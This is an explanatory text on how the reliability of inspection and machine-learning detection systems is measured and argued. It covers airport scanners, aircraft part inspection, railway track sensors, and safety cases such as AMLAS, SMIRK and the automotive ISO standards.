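The lists of approved scanners do not show how well the detection software performs in daily use, and the authorities may know less about this than they should. In another report that year, the GAO found that TSA confirmed a machine's detection ability before installing it and then relied on routine calibration, which shows that the machine is working but not that it still meets detection requirements.

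In 2015 and 2016 officials removed a sample of machines from airports and sent them to the government's laboratory, which found that some explosives trace detectors no longer met the requirements. These machines analyse chemical residue on swabs rather than images, so the result does not directly apply to X-ray software. But X-ray scanners also age, and their software then receives images unlike those in the approval trial. If the software missed a threat as a result, screeners at the checkpoint would see only an image and no alarm.

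TSA reported that its officers stopped 6,678 guns at checkpoints in 2024, about one for every 135,000 passengers, and that most were loaded. This count is a lower limit on how many passengers carried a gun, and it can't be used to calculate a detection rate because nobody knows how many guns got through. A fall in the count could mean that passengers had become more careful or that the scanners had got worse. TSA could show which by publishing the share of planted guns that its officers found, with enough delay to limit the value to attackers.

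### The crack in the fan disc

A missed flaw in an aircraft part can stay hidden for years, but when the part breaks, the fracture surface often shows how the crack grew. On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10 carrying 296 people, burst over Iowa. Debris cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems that moved the flight controls. The crew steered with the two remaining engines and reached Sioux City, where the aircraft broke up on landing and 112 people died.

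The NTSB traced the failure to the titanium disc that held the engine's fan blades. A brittle impurity had formed in the metal during manufacture in the early 1970s, and a fatigue crack grew from it over thousands of flights. United had last inspected the disc 760 flights before the accident. Inspectors coated it with a fluorescent dye that seeps into cracks and looked for glowing lines under ultraviolet light. Investigators estimated from the fracture surface that the crack was almost half an inch (12 mm) long when the disc was inspected.

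The board blamed the airline's inspection process for not allowing enough for human limitations. Inspectors had to examine a large, heavy part that hung from a cable. The part almost never had a crack, so, like baggage screeners, they rarely saw what they were looking for. Nobody could establish whether the cable had hidden part of the disc or the dye had not entered the crack.

One accident cannot show that the method had a low probability of detection. If it found 98% of cracks that long, inspectors would still miss about ten in 500 discs with such cracks, and investigators would examine only the missed discs that later broke. To estimate the detection rate, engineers need to know how many cracks inspectors found as well as how many they missed, or they need a trial on parts with known flaws.

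### Images that people looked at twice

In two later accidents, inspection images had shown the crack that was missed. Pratt & Whitney inspects some of its hollow titanium fan blades with thermal acoustic imaging. A machine sends high-frequency sound through the blade, which makes the faces of any crack rub together and warm up, and an infrared camera records the heat. An inspector then decides whether a bright spot is a crack.

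In February 2018 one of these blades broke on United Flight 1175 as it approached Honolulu, but the aircraft landed safely. The NTSB found that inspection images from 2010 and 2015 both showed a warm spot where the crack later grew, and that the inspector had attributed it to paint. Pratt & Whitney still classed the method as a new and emerging technology after more than ten years of use, so it did not need a formal programme for training and certifying inspectors.

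In 2018 the company re-examined images from earlier inspections, including 2016 images of a blade that returned to service and broke in February 2021. The blade was on United Flight 328, which scattered engine parts over a Denver suburb before landing without injuries. The NTSB concluded that the inspections had missed low-level signs of cracking and were too far apart. The blade had flown 2,979 of the 6,500 flights permitted between inspections.

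Investigators who know where a blade broke will find a faint spot there more convincing than would an inspector who has to search the whole image. The 2018 review partly answers this objection, because the reviewers did not remove this blade even though they knew that an inspector had dismissed a real crack in another. A second look at the same image is a weak safeguard against faint cracks. A shorter interval between inspections would help more, because the next scan would be more likely to happen after the crack has grown but before the blade breaks.

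The two cases also matter for anyone training a network on old inspection images. If the labels come from inspectors' decisions, the network learns that certain warm spots are paint when some of them are cracks, and testing it against the same labels would count those mistakes as correct. Developers can avoid this by cutting up some rejected and accepted blades to see what was inside. This is expensive, but the result does not depend on anyone's reading of an image.

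### Automated inspection of railway track

Railways have one of the larger field records of automated inspection. American freight companies mount lasers, cameras and other sensors on trains to measure the shape of the track while running at normal speed. In trials that began in 2018, several companies used these measurements and sent human inspectors out less often. The Association of American Railroads, which represents the companies, reports that the rate of serious defects in track shape fell by more than 90%.

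The falling defect count is useful evidence about the condition of the track, but it does not give the system's detection rate. Crews repair the defects that the system finds, so later inspections find fewer. The count would fall in the same way if the sensors consistently missed one kind of defect, because that kind would never be counted. The companies also wanted permission to reduce visual inspections, so they had an interest in the result.

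The track workers' union objects that the technology can detect only about a quarter of the kinds of defect covered by federal rules. A broken bolt or a washed-out bank may not change the track's shape until the track is close to failing. Counting kinds of defect exaggerates the gap if the sensors cover those that cause most derailments, but the union's objection still raises the right question, which is whether the sensors miss defects that inspectors would find. To test this, a railway could send inspectors over a random sample of track soon after the sensors had passed, without telling them the results, and record what each found. This would reveal defects that only people catch, though not those that both miss.

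## Safety cases: combining the evidence into one argument

In a safety case, engineers state what they believe is safe and under which conditions, explain why, and attach evidence to each step. They have to deal with evidence against their claim as well as evidence for it. For example, American railways that wanted fewer visual inspections could cite a falling defect count, while the track workers' union could point to defects that the sensors cannot find. Regulators already require safety cases for nuclear plants and air-traffic control.

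### The parts of the argument

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the car detects pedestrians early enough to stop". Its context sets the conditions under which it must hold, for example on dry rural roads at up to 70 km/h. The argument breaks the claim into smaller ones and explains why the claim is true if they all are. In this example, the smaller claims are that the camera has a clear view, the detector reports the person in enough frames, and the brakes respond within half a second. Evidence, such as a test report, supports each of the smallest claims. An assumption is something the engineers rely on without proving it, such as that drivers keep the windscreen clean.

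Many engineers draw the safety argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a widely used standard for these diagrams.

A test result of 98% recall supports only a claim about the test images. The safety case also needs reasons to believe that those images resemble what the system will see on the road, and that missing 2% of objects is acceptable.

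### From a missed stop sign to a number

The second explanation has to start from the harm. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a car that might drive past a stop sign. Engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles they can tolerate, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. They divide this by the number of signs the car will meet over that distance to get the permitted chance of missing any one sign. That chance, the frame rate and the way the planning software combines frames determine how often the detector must succeed in a single frame. The car's top speed and worst-case braking determine how far away it must detect the sign.

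In the example, the detector must find the sign in 95% of frames taken within 80 metres of it and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. False detections must occur in fewer than 1% of frames.

The step from signs to frames is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose the car stops if it detects the sign in at least five of the ten frames before it has to brake. If misses were independent and the detector succeeded in 95% of frames, the car would drive past about 1 sign in 360,000. But if branches completely hide 1 sign in 20 and the detector finds all the others in every frame, it also succeeds in 95% of frames, and the car drives past 1 sign in 20.

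Salay and colleagues designed a template that makes this link explicit. In simplified form, it limits the probability of a crash caused by perception errors:

$$P(\text{crash}) \le \sum_i P(S_i)\,P(M_i \mid S_i)\,P(\text{crash} \mid S_i, M_i) + r$$

Each S is a dangerous situation, such as waiting to turn left while another car approaches. M is a run of errors that would make the car act wrongly in that situation, and r covers the situations that nobody listed. If the left turn occurs in 1 drive in 100, the run of errors occurs in 1 of every 10,000 such turns, and half of those runs end in a crash, this situation contributes 1 crash in 2 million drives.

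Engineers can start from an acceptable total and divide it among the situations, or start from test results and add them up. For r, Salay and colleagues suggest using an American list of situations that covers 99.4% of reported crashes, leaving 0.6%. That figure comes from human drivers, and a car with a faulty detector may crash in situations where people rarely do.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

The University of York's method, AMLAS, divides the work on a machine-learning component into six stages. Paterson and colleagues apply each stage to the stop-sign detector.

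1. **Scope.** The team describes the vehicle, its surroundings and the detector's job, and takes over the requirements from the vehicle's hazard analysis.
2. **Requirements.** Engineers translate these into terms that a developer can test. In the example, mean average precision must be at least 0.90, including in rain, fog, glare and poor light, and for damaged or partly hidden signs.
3. **Data.** The images must be relevant, accurately labelled, balanced between classes, and complete enough to cover the listed conditions. A British car's developer who uses German images has to remove signs that do not exist in Britain. The team also sets some images aside for the final check.
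4. **Training.** Developers record each choice of network and training method, with their reasons. If several networks meet the requirements, they choose between them by weighing misses against false alarms.
5. **Verification.** People who did not develop the network test it on the images set aside, which include deliberately difficult ones. They may also find the density of fog at which it stops meeting the requirement, and prove limited properties mathematically.
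6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the network on the vehicle's computer, which may store its weights less precisely, and repeat the tests. They also plan how to monitor it in use.

If a stage fails, the team may have to return to an earlier one. The method produces a documented trail from the hazard to the test images, but it does not guarantee that each step is sound. For example, a mean average precision of 0.90 does not mean that the detector finds the sign in 95% of frames at the threshold used in the car, so the team would have to show this separately.

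Stage 3 can also become very large. The conditions in the example have 1,728 combinations. Before the team removes those that cannot occur, 300 images of each would come to more than half a million images. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question how to define precise measures for safety requirements, justify the demands on data, and keep the evidence valid once the system is in use.

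### SMIRK, a complete published example

Companies seldom publish their safety cases, so Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built a pedestrian-braking system called SMIRK and released its software, images and complete AMLAS argument (*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, 2022). SMIRK works only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever putting it in a real car.

The operating conditions were kept very narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed.

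When the radar finds an object that the car will hit within four seconds, a YOLOv5 detector checks the camera image for a person. If it finds one, a runtime monitor compares that part of the image with the training images and can reject the detection as unfamiliar. The car brakes only if the detection passes this check and some simple rules, such as one that rejects pedestrians detected in mid-air.

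In their hazard analysis, the developers identified two dangers: missing a pedestrian and braking for no reason. They rated the first as more severe, but the second as much harder for the driver to counteract. From this analysis they derived numerical limits for the detector. They also required it to recognize people of any size or appearance, in any upright pose.

The simulator had eight human figures. Borg and colleagues used three to train the detector, two for internal tests and three for the final check. Engineers from a company that had not developed the network ran that check on 208,884 images. The table compares the main limits with the results.

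| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correct detection, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Images with a miss, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per 100 images, within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

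The detector alone exceeded the limit on false alarms, even though the developers had set its confidence threshold to meet that limit on earlier images from the same simulator. Adding the monitor brought false alarms within the limit, but it rejected about nine correct detections for every false alarm it removed.

It also raised the share of sequences with repeated misses to 2.3%. The written requirement allows only 1%, but the test report uses a limit of 3%, so Borg and colleagues count the result as a pass. This discrepancy is more serious than its size suggests because repeated misses are the errors most likely to delay braking.

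The monitor's mistakes were also uneven across the three figures in the final images, a woman in business clothes, a child and a male road worker. Of the 2,762 correct detections it rejected, 2,546 were of the worker, probably because none of the training figures wore work clothes. All the rejections happened within 50 metres. Since each figure followed the same scripted paths, the worker's miss rate at that distance must have been about 8%, above the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for children, whom they considered the most difficult group, but not for the worker. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it also never checks it again, so a single mistake could prevent braking for the rest of an approach.

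The team then tested the whole system. From 2,430 possible pedestrian scenarios they chose 25, so that every pair of settings, such as a child and a fast car, occurred together at least once. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all of them. It still hit the pedestrian twice, in scenarios that began with the person only 15 or 20 metres away. It did not brake in any of the 13 scenarios with a cone, cube or other simple shape, and it passed again when the team varied all the scenarios slightly at random. Even if the 26 runs with simple shapes were independent, they could not rule out a false-braking rate of 11%.

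The safety case therefore does not show that SMIRK recognizes people regardless of their appearance, because the final check covered only three figures. It also shows nothing about real roads, which have dogs, signposts and shadows instead of the simulated cubes. Every simulated pedestrian had the same radar signature, so the tests could not show whether the radar detects some people poorly.

These gaps are visible only because Borg and colleagues published so much. They also report that companies in the project were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability, and that the team largely removed the record of each company's contributions. A manufacturer could not remove that record, because someone must be accountable for each claim.

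### What the car standards require

ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how easily people can control it. The ratings give either a level from A to D, with D the strictest, or "quality management", which means ordinary good practice is enough.

A vision system can be dangerous even when nothing in it is faulty, and ISO 21448 addresses this kind of hazard. It requires developers to identify the conditions that can trigger a hazard, reduce the resulting risk, and test the system in known hazardous situations. They must then search for unknown hazardous situations and show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

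The same component can need much more attention under ISO 21448 than under ISO 26262. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. Its perception software might mistake a similar road nearby for the motorway and offer the feature there. The paper's ISO 26262 analysis gives this hazard only the quality-management rating, but ISO 21448 requires a further risk assessment because somebody could be hurt and the driver might not regain control.

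ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds a process for AI components. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI, link each one to data requirements, test the result, and monitor it in operation. They must also get any modified system reapproved before it returns to use.

The document specifies these goals but leaves open how developers should verify, quantify and trace the requirements in practice (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026, *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*). Two competent teams could therefore follow it and set very different limits.

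Abbaspour and colleagues show how difficult it is to choose limits on errors. In their worked example, the software that recognizes the motorway must be right at least 99% of the time and wrong no more than once in ten hours. If it gives five answers a second, that is 180,000 in ten hours, so the first limit allows 1,800 wrong answers and the second allows one. They offer the example only as a proof of concept, but a real safety case would have to establish which limit follows from the hazard.

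Apollo is an open-source driving system led by the Chinese company Baidu. In 2024 Sangeeth Kochanthara and colleagues published an assessment of its perception software for use on a Dutch highway. They identified 58 safety requirements and found that the design met 38. It met all the requirements for conventional software but did not meet most of those specific to machine learning.

The study examined the design, so it counted a requirement as met if the design provided for it, whether or not the measure worked well on the road. The figure of 38 out of 58 also doesn't measure how safe the system is, since one missing safeguard may matter more than ten that are present. Still, the pattern is plausible, because engineers have had decades to learn how to make conventional software safe and much less time with neural networks.

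### A robot that stops for people

Factories usually use cages and light barriers to keep people away from fast robots, or run the robots slowly. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues) describes a project at the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS to replace some of these measures with a person detector. A robot arm works in a hall where trained staff walk and driverless carts carry goods. The arm must stop when a person comes near but keep working when a cart does.

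The top requirement is that a forceful collision between the arm and a person be improbable. To make this precise, the team listed the conditions in the hall, including lighting, dust and possible hiding places. Based on existing standards, they assume that people walk at up to 1.6 metres per second and move their limbs at up to 2 metres per second. If the camera and software take 0.2 seconds to respond and the arm takes 0.3 seconds to stop, a hand can move a metre before the arm stops. At ten frames a second, each further missed frame adds 20 centimetres.

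Kurzidem and colleagues got little help from the machinery standards, which apply the same requirements to AI as to other software without explaining how to meet them. ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification on AI in safety functions, was still in preparation, so the team used ISO/PAS 8800 from the car industry.

They consider it impossible to derive definite performance limits for the network at the start, so they begin with incomplete requirements and refine them as tests reveal weaknesses. This is realistic, but it could tempt a team to settle on whatever limit its network already meets. An outside reviewer should therefore be able to see every change to a limit and the reason for it.

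Unlike a car, the robot can usually stop safely whenever the detector's output is uncertain. False alarms therefore only delay production, unless they stop the robot so often that staff switch off the detector.

### A scanner that clears bags by itself

The same kind of argument could support software that clears cabin bags without showing them to a screener. The main claim might be that the software alone misses no larger a share of the weapons and explosives on a stated list than screeners and software together miss today. Without the list, the claim would also cover items the software was never designed to find.

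The table sketches the supporting claims and shows which evidence outsiders can see.

| Supporting claim | Evidence needed | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| The permitted miss rate is low enough | Government analysis of the threat | Names of the standards, but not the rates |
| The software finds each listed item | Laboratory trials with hidden items | Which machines passed, but not their results |
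| The trial bags resemble those at this airport | Comparison of scans from both | Almost nothing |
| The scanner still works as it did in the trial | Regular tests with known items | Test methods, but few results |
| Bags that the software cannot judge go to a person | Tests of a runtime monitor | A few academic studies |
| Staff find the item after an alarm | Experiments and covert tests | Experiments, and leaked test results |
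| Updates do not make detection worse | Repeated trials after each change | Some certifications, but no results |

To support a claim that the miss rate is below 1% for each of twelve kinds of item, a government laboratory would need to test about 3,600 different bags in total without a miss, which is manageable.

Attackers are harder to deal with because they choose what to carry and how to hide it, so a miss rate measured on typical test bags does not apply to them. The safety case would need separate tests in which people who know the software well try to defeat it. The results would have to stay secret, so only reviewers with security clearance could judge whether the argument holds. An airport could still publish the structure of the argument without its numbers, so that outsiders could check whether an important step is missing.

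### European law after the 2026 changes

The European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI to manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep technical records and provide for human oversight. These duties do not apply directly to cars or aviation-security equipment, which remain under their own laws, but the European Commission must take them into account when it writes new technical rules under those laws.

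Rules from 2022 require manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and approval authorities audit how they manage safety. Airports may use only security equipment that meets EU standards.

Under the original AI Act, a detector that stops a robot would have had to satisfy both the Act and the machinery rules. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, removed this overlap by exempting machinery from the Act's direct requirements and letting the Commission add AI requirements to the machinery rules instead. It also postponed to August 2028 the duties for AI in products that remain directly under the Act.

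The new Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". Manufacturers may disagree about whether this covers a network whose weights are fixed after training, as in the Fraunhofer project. A network that looks for cracks in turbine blades is not normally a safety component of a machine, so it falls under its industry's qualification rules.

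### Biased authors and unread documents

An engineer who has to argue that a system is safe tends to look for evidence that it is. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) also notes that teams sometimes construct the argument to document decisions they have already made. At that point an objection would mean redesigning the product, so few people want to find one.

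A safety case can be approved despite serious gaps, as the Nimrod accident shows. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and that the people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had approved the work without reading the reports properly.

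Independent review therefore helps only if the reviewers have time, access to the raw results and the power to refuse approval. Reviewers can also check the results themselves. For SMIRK, a reviewer with the test results could have recalculated the miss rate for each figure in an afternoon.

Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, requires anyone writing a safety case to write down possible counter-arguments, called defeaters, and either refute each one or accept it openly as a remaining risk. A defeater for SMIRK might be "the monitor rejects people in unfamiliar clothes". Refuting it would have required the results for the road worker.

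People can write down only the objections, or defeaters, they think of, and an author may choose easy ones. Chen and colleagues, from the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, try to reduce these omissions with a checklist. They divide a vehicle's life into requirements, testing and use, and look in each phase for problems with people, machines, methods, materials, measurements and surroundings. This makes omissions less likely, but a team can still fill in the checklist thoughtlessly. It would be better to have somebody outside the team write the defeaters and to reward them for finding ones that hold.

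### How much doubt is left

Most safety cases conclude that the system is acceptably safe but give no estimate of how likely that conclusion is to be wrong. Small doubts about individual claims can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Suppose an argument needs 20 claims to be true and the engineers are 95% sure of each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all 20 are true is only 36%. To be 95% sure of the whole argument without assuming independence, the engineers would need to be 99.75% sure of each claim.

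Engineers can calculate such figures for a miss rate measured in many independent trials. They have no such method for the probability that the hazard analysis is complete, and a made-up number would only look precise. Bloomfield and Rushby instead aim for an argument so thorough that no credible new information would change the verdict. This standard is very hard to meet for a car on public roads, where new situations keep appearing.

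A practical compromise is to calculate the risk where there are data and list the other doubts separately. The template by Salay and colleagues allows this, because its term r separates the unlisted situations from the measured risks. Regulators could then see whether most of the remaining doubt is about the detector's miss rate or about whether the list of hazards is complete. More tests would reduce only the first kind of doubt.

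### Keeping the argument up to date

A safety case describes one version of a system, but developers may retrain a network every few weeks, and rewriting the whole argument each time would be impractical. In the template by Salay and colleagues, retraining affects only the claims about errors in individual frames. Claims about how often a car has to turn left across traffic can stay the same, because the detector does not affect this unless the car plans around the detector's weaknesses, for example by avoiding busy roads.

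A hazard analysis may need revision even when the software has not changed, either because the world around the system changes or because use reveals a danger the analysis missed. Paterson and colleagues mention a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. After it was deployed, users discovered that it could identify cancer correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue. The original hazard analysis had not included this danger, so the team had to revise the analysis.

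UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles, deals with such changes by requiring indicators tied to the claims in the safety case. If an indicator crosses its limit, the claim is no longer credible and the company has to investigate, even if nobody has been hurt. For example, an airport might claim that its software misses no more than 5% of planted knives. If that is true, 600 test bags a month should produce at most about 30 misses. Chance alone would rarely produce 45, so a month with 45 misses would be a good reason to send all bags back to human screeners until somebody finds the cause.

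For a car, waiting for crashes would be too slow. Better indicators are how far away the car first detects pedestrians and how often it loses track of one who is still in view. The company needs reliable records to calculate these indicators. If the records have gaps like those in Tesla's crash data, an indicator could stay below its limit only because some incidents weren't counted.
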